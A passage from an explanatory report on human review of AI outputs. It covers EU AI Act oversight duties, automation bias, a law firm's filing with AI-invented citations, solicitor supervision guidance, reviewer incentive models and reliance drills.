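Critics worry about the wider access to sensitive data. In January 2026, according to Mondaq, EU data protection authorities raised concerns about this part of the proposal and said the changes must not weaken fundamental rights. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, says in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the final law "weakens or complicates" the safeguards. The European Disability Forum (EDF, 2026) objects that the law makes sensitive data easier to process instead of placing stronger duties on those who develop and use AI. It considers this especially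 dangerous for groups that already face discrimination.

The conditions address part of this criticism, because an organisation cannot collect such data just in case they prove useful. But the forum is right that permission will not help patients if nobody runs the tests. Article 4a does not require a hospital to check whether its software misses more names from some ethnic groups.

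## Rules that require human review, and ways to test it

The EU's AI Act is stricter about human review than about bias testing. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee every high-risk AI system, including software for hiring, credit scoring and welfare decisions. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

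### What a reviewer must be able to do

Article 14(4) lists five abilities, which apply as far as is appropriate and proportionate. For a recruiter using software that ranks job applicants, they could mean the following:

| Item | The reviewer must be able to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected results | The recruiter knows that the software reads scanned résumés badly, and notices when it ranks them all last |
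| (b) | Remain aware of the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much (automation bias) | The recruiter remembers that a high rank can make a weak application look better |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly, using the interpretation tools available | The recruiter knows whether a score of 80 means an 80% chance of success or a better score than 80% of applicants |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The recruiter interviews someone the software ranked low |
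| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system safely with a button or similar procedure | The recruiter halts the ranking when an update starts rejecting everyone from one college |

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the Act generally also requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This protects against one person's lapse, but it helps less if both people tend to miss the same errors, as the clinicians who de-identified nursing notes did.

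Checking tools can help with several of these items. For example, an explanation tool helps a reviewer interpret a score, and a bias report can reveal an anomaly. However, item (b) mentions only the output of the high-risk system, so it does not clearly cover a reviewer who relies too much on a separate tool that checks that system.

### Providers, deployers and the new dates

Article 14 places most duties on the provider, which must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Under Article 26(2), the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In the hiring example, the software company must build the override function and explain the scores, while the employer must choose a suitable recruiter and give them enough time and the power to disagree.

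Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank to turn the Act's requirements into questions for companies that build hiring tools. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* reports that a company that builds its tool on another firm's language model may lack the technical information it needs to show that it complies. The employer may then struggle to oversee the tool.

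These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, the July 2026 amendment that also widened the exception for bias testing, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, it postponed them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

### What a duty of awareness can achieve

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first rule in EU law to name a cognitive bias, automation bias. They doubt that awareness alone will achieve much, partly because the Act makes the provider responsible for raising it, although the bias occurs among the deployer's staff. The provider controls the screen design and the instructions, but automation bias also depends on workload, tiredness, training and whether people have to answer for their decisions. For example, a software company that displays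 a warning cannot stop an employer from giving one recruiter 400 applications a day. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore read Article 26(2) as requiring deployers to raise awareness too, as far as they control the causes of the bias.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a warning alone is not enough to comply with the Act, because the Act requires oversight to be effective and a provider that never tests its warning cannot know whether it works. Courts have not yet had a chance to rule on this, but the evidence supports Laux and Ruschemeier's doubts about warnings. General notices that AI can make mistakes have had weak and mixed effects, and in the Joint Research Centre's experiment a biased system influenced people who knew it was biased.

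A regulator would also find it hard to prove that a reviewer was unaware. One bad decision is not enough, since careful people make mistakes. Proving a pattern requires many decisions and a right answer for each, which people may disagree about. In one example Laux and Ruschemeier discuss, a company interviews three of ten women and four of ten men. The impact ratio is 0.75, below the provider's own limit of 0.8, but interviewing one more woman would raise it to 1. The reviewer may reasonably consider the process fair, and has to follow discrimination law rather than the provider's limit. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine working conditions and check how long each decision took.

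Providers might also push reviewers towards under-reliance, for example by making the software label every output as uncertain. The needless overrides would harm applicants and employers. The Act mentions automation bias but not under-reliance. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest this omission may reflect a preference for human mistakes over decisions effectively handed to a machine.

They also identify a gap in the Act's coverage. A provider can decide that its system is not high-risk if, for example, the system is not meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper human review. But people may still follow the system's suggestions. New York City's hiring law has a similar weakness because it exempts software whose score an employer describes as one consideration among several.

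Another EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if it largely determines whether a lender grants a loan, even when someone at the lender has the formal power to decide. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could meet the AI Act's oversight requirements and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

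They mainly propose that the technical standards for the Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI. The best evidence would come from testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias, but they think legislators are unlikely to require this everywhere because of the cost.

### A court filing that passed a second review

People who have been warned about AI errors can still fail to catch them. In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, an American law firm with more than 900 lawyers, apologised to a New York bankruptcy judge for an emergency motion containing invented citations and misquoted authorities. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026) describes the firm's letter. The firm required lawyers to complete two training modules before using generative AI, and checked that they had done so. The training warned them about invented cases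 and told them to "trust nothing and verify everything". Firm policy also required them to verify AI output independently.

According to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal, the letter said these policies were not followed and a second review also missed the invented citations. Lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner, which represented opposing parties, found the citations. Sullivan & Cromwell then reviewed its other filings in the case and found only minor errors that it did not attribute to AI.

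The published accounts do not explain what the second reviewer did. Someone who reads a motion for its argument may not notice that a cited case does not exist, which looking up every case should reveal. Each person may also have assumed that the other had checked the citations. At the AI conferences that checked references in several stages, reviewers at least knew which references to look up.

Boies Schiller had a strong reason to check the motion closely, because mistakes in it could help its clients. But earlier in 2026, Law360 reports, the firm apologised for failing to catch hallucinated content that a lawyer at another firm it was working with had contributed to a filing on its own side. Courts cannot count on opponents to find every error. Sullivan & Cromwell's motion, for example, asked for some measures *ex parte*, meaning without first hearing the other side.

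### What solicitors' supervisors should check

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, expects supervisors to do more than set up a review procedure. The SRA (2026) published new supervision guidance on 12 June, after a court ruling on which litigation tasks solicitors can delegate. The short section on AI in the SRA's *Effective supervision* tells firms to ensure that AI-assisted work receives appropriate human review and that an authorised person keeps ultimate responsibility.

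Under the guidance's general advice, supervisors who check only a sample of someone's work should include items that the person did not ask them to look at. In one of its fictional cases, a partner helps paralegals with difficult questions but never samples their routine advice on leases. A housing developer changes its standard lease, the paralegals keep using the old template, and nobody notices for more than five years. The partner missed the mistake because the paralegals did not know they needed help, just as a tool can miss an AI fault.

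In August, the SRA's *Misuse of AI* (2026) warned that supervisors may themselves break the rules if false citations reach a court without adequate review. According to New Law Journal, the regulator had received 42 reports of possible AI misuse in the year to July 2026. That count includes breaches of confidentiality but not invented citations that went unnoticed or unreported.

Software can now do some of the citation checking. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) describes Mellea-LRC, a free program that extracts the citations from a filing, checks that each case exists and assesses whether it supports the filing's argument. It takes about eight minutes per document, which is fast enough for many urgent filings. The developers tested it on 26 court filings with false citations, but Georgia Tech gives no detection rate or false positive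 rate. A lawyer can quickly confirm that a case exists, but should review the program's assessment of whether the case supports the argument more carefully, because that takes legal judgement.

### Why review weakens as tools improve

A reviewer who needs three minutes to check an item properly will find, on average, one fault an hour if one item in 20 is faulty. If the AI improves and only one in 1,000 is faulty, finding a fault takes 50 hours. The reviewer may then check carefully for more than a week of full-time work and approve every item.

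It is partly rational for reviewers to become less critical as faults become rarer. The reviewers in the earlier signal-detection example had a sensitivity (d′) of 2. If such a reviewer judges items by impression, and a miss is as bad as a needless objection, the threshold that produces the fewest mistakes catches about 32% of faults when one item in 20 is faulty. When one in 1,000 is faulty, the best threshold catches fewer than 1%, because almost every suspicion is now a false alarm. A miss would have to be about 53 times as serious as a needless objection to justify catching 32% again. Reviewers could catch more faults by looking up sources, but this is slow and rarely finds anything when faults are so rare.

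The reviewer may also lose skill. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models this with a formula for the smallest share of items a person must work through without relying on the AI to keep their ability:

h = γ / (φπ + γ)

Here π is the AI's failure rate, φ is the skill gained from working through a failure, and γ is the skill lost on each item left to the AI. If a person gains as much skill from working through one failure as they lose over 20 items left to the AI, the required share is 50% when the AI fails once in 20 items and 98% when it fails once in 1,000. The paper estimates that the share is above 90% for radiologists.

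These results depend heavily on the assumption that people learn only from failures. The paper concludes that the required share still rises as the AI improves if checking correct outputs also builds some skill. But the rise can be much smaller. If people learn a tenth as much from checking a correct output as from working through a failure, the shares in this example become 26% and 33%.

Inexperienced reviewers have less skill to fall back on. *The Institutional Window* cites an experiment in which the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The drop shows how strongly a wrong suggestion can mislead people, but it doesn't show that using AI had eroded their skills.

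### What it costs to pay for vigilance

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School have analysed the same problem as a question of pay. Knowledge at Wharton summarises their result, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. As AI errors become rarer, an organisation has to pay employees more to make careful review worthwhile for them. It may rationally choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged, delay adopting AI, or let the AI work alone and accept occasional failures. The summary suggests a better option would be using AI with predictable weaknesses, so that people know which items to check.

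Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. In their model, the AI is wrong with probability *p*, and the reviewer catches an error with probability *q*, which depends on effort. The share of items that end up correct is

1 − p × (1 − q)

If *p* is tiny, this share is close to 1 even if the reviewer makes no effort. Paying reviewers for correct results therefore mostly rewards them for the AI's work.

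Suppose a proper check costs the reviewer £1 worth of effort and catches every fault. The employer pays a reward for each item that ends up correct, on top of any fixed wage. When one item in 20 is faulty, checking raises the chance of earning the reward by 5 percentage points, so the reward must be at least £20. When one item in 1,000 is faulty, it must be £1,000:

| Cost of motivating careful checks on 1,000 items | One fault in 20 | One fault in 1,000 |
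|---|---|---|
| Reward for every correct item | £20,000 | £1,000,000 |
| £20 for each planted error caught, with errors planted in 5% of items | £1,000 | £1,000 |

The second row is the solution Yin and colleagues propose. The employer puts known errors into a small share of the items and pays a bonus for catching them. Since reviewers do not know which items contain these errors, they have a reason to check every item, however reliable the AI is.

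The paradox is less severe under some other arrangements. Yin and colleagues prove that pay based only on correct results must keep rising as faults become rarer, even under more complex schemes, but the minimum they derive rises much more slowly. When faults fall from one in 20 items to one in 1,000, the minimum for a reviewer who does not mind risk rises by a factor of about 2.3 instead of 50. An employer could also pay £1,000 for each real fault caught, which would cost an average of £1 per item at one fault in 1,000. But reviewers might wait weeks for a bonus, and somebody would have to confirm that each fault was real.

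Professional discipline threatens people with a loss instead of offering a reward. In the example, a £1,000 penalty for each missed fault would give the reviewer the same incentive as the £1,000 reward, without costing the employer £1 million. Yin and colleagues exclude penalties from their model. Solicitors do face penalties, but only if someone discovers the fault. The threat of embarrassment was evidently not enough at Sullivan & Cromwell.

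All this assumes that reviewers know how often the AI fails and care only about pay and effort. Many people also want to do their job well, and they may misjudge the AI. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines how such misjudgments affect reviewers' effort, and therefore whether a better AI leads to better joint results.

### Reliance drills

Planted errors can also measure how well people review. In a reliance drill, an organisation secretly adds a mistake to an AI's output and records whether the user notices. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, compare these drills to the fake scam emails that companies send to test their staff.

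The main example is a doctor who uses AI to draft emails to patients. The organisers first decide what kind of mistake to add, such as a small but medically important error, and assess the risk. They then alter perhaps one email in 1,000. If the doctor tries to send an altered email, the system blocks it and tells the doctor about the mistake. Afterwards, the organisers check that the drill has caused no harm. Doctors who keep missing errors get training, while widespread failures may mean that the organisation should change its procedures or stop using the AI for that task.

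The best argument for drills is that the organisers know the right answer, so they do not have to argue afterwards about whether an output was wrong. They also do not have to wait for a rare natural fault. Drills give reviewers practice and a reason to stay alert. The AI Act does not mention drills, but a provider or deployer could use the results as evidence that its oversight is effective.

Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that a planted error could hurt someone if it escapes the drill, so drills should not interrupt emergencies, and some work, such as nuclear command, is too dangerous for drills outside a training environment. They also acknowledge that staff may become anxious about being tricked, reject good advice or switch to AI tools that their employer does not monitor. Mitchell and colleagues add that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could use to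 judge people's performance. Staff may also learn to do well on the tests without reviewing more carefully. An organisation can reduce these problems by telling staff that drills take place, discussing the results with them and using the results to improve working conditions before it considers discipline.

A reviewer who objects to everything will pass every drill, so the organisation must also count objections to sound items. Missing a planted error does not always show over-reliance as Hunter and colleagues define it, because the person might have done no better without the AI. To measure over-reliance, the organisation must also have people work on some comparable items without AI help. The planted errors must also resemble real ones. Yin and colleagues recommend reusing the AI's past mistakes, which are harder to distinguish from ordinary work than invented ones.

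Scores for individual doctors will usually be too uncertain to be fair. A doctor who sends 20 AI-drafted emails a day would receive a planted error only about once every 50 working days. If the doctor catches four out of five, the true detection rate could be between about 28% and 99%. Results for a whole department are more useful. If 100 doctors together catch 400 of 500 planted errors, their average detection rate is probably between 76% and 83%.

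There is still no evidence that drills improve real work. Hunter and colleagues outline a trial that would divide about 150 medical students into groups working without AI, with AI, and with AI plus one or two drills, but they report no results. Yin and colleagues tested their payment scheme in simulations using survey and protein data, where it achieved the same statistical precision for 70% to 80% less money. But the simulated reviewers always responded rationally to the bonus, which real reviewers may not do.

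An organisation should test how people use a checking tool by planting two kinds of error. A false flag on a sound item tests whether reviewers act on the tool's mistakes (errors of commission), and a known fault that the tool has not flagged tests whether they overlook it too (errors of omission). A law firm, for example, could add an invented case to a draft marked as cleared by its citation checker, then see whether the second reviewer finds it before the draft leaves the firm.

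### Override rates, time and written reasons

Organisations can also use records they already keep to check how well human review is working, without tricking reviewers. The simplest measure is the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change or reject. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching whether it falls over time or as the work becomes more complex, because a fall could mean that reviewers have stopped paying attention.

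But a falling rate could also mean that the AI has improved, and very different work can produce the same rate. If 20 of 1,000 outputs are faulty, a reviewer who overrides 18 faulty outputs and two sound ones has the same 2% override rate as a reviewer who overrides two faulty outputs and 18 sound ones. A high rate isn't proof of good review either, since professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment rejected much of the AI's advice without choosing better applicants. To interpret the rate, someone has to re-examine a sample of the overridden and accepted outputs.

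Time per decision is most useful for spotting reviews that were too short to be thorough, such as 20 seconds to check 30 legal citations. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest looking for reviewers whose approvals get faster while their approval rate stays the same, or who spend no longer on complex items. However, spending less time on some items can be sensible, as it was in the fact-checking experiment when the tool's score was close to certain. A long review may just mean that someone left the document open.

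Written reasons are weak evidence of review if reviewers can copy them from the AI, as most of the specialists in causal inference did. It is better to ask for something reviewers can produce only by checking. A lawyer could record the page of the judgment that supports each citation, and a recruiter could note which part of a résumé contradicts the software's summary. Mitchell and colleagues propose asking reviewers what evidence would change their minds, and tracking whether they look for more information when the stakes are higher. Such questions are best kept for important decisions, because reviewers who face them every time will start answering by routine.

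### Deciding first and checking at random

An organisation can measure the effect of a tool's report if reviewers record a decision before seeing it. Suppose a reviewer is right on 70 of 100 cases at first, then corrects 12 mistakes and abandons five right answers after seeing the report. The reviewer is now right on 77 cases, so the tool helps overall, but the five bad changes show where it misleads. The organisation could not work out the number of corrections or bad changes from the override rate.

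Deciding twice takes extra time, so an organisation could require it for only a random share of cases, perhaps one in 20. Those cases would also give reviewers regular practice without the tool. Some reviewers may resent the interruption, since there is early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance.

Random checks of accepted and unflagged items can uncover kinds of real faults that nobody thought to plant. In another of the SRA's fictional cases, a supervisor at a claims firm speaks to paralegals only when they have questions. The firm then changes its procedure so that supervisors pick live files from each paralegal at random every month. When faults are rare, a small sample will usually contain none, so planted errors are a more practical way to measure whether reviewers would notice faults.

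The person doing these checks should not know what the tool or the first reviewer decided. An organisation can hide this by mixing flagged, unflagged and overridden items in one batch and removing the earlier decisions. It should also give the checker the original source, such as the lease or the judgment.
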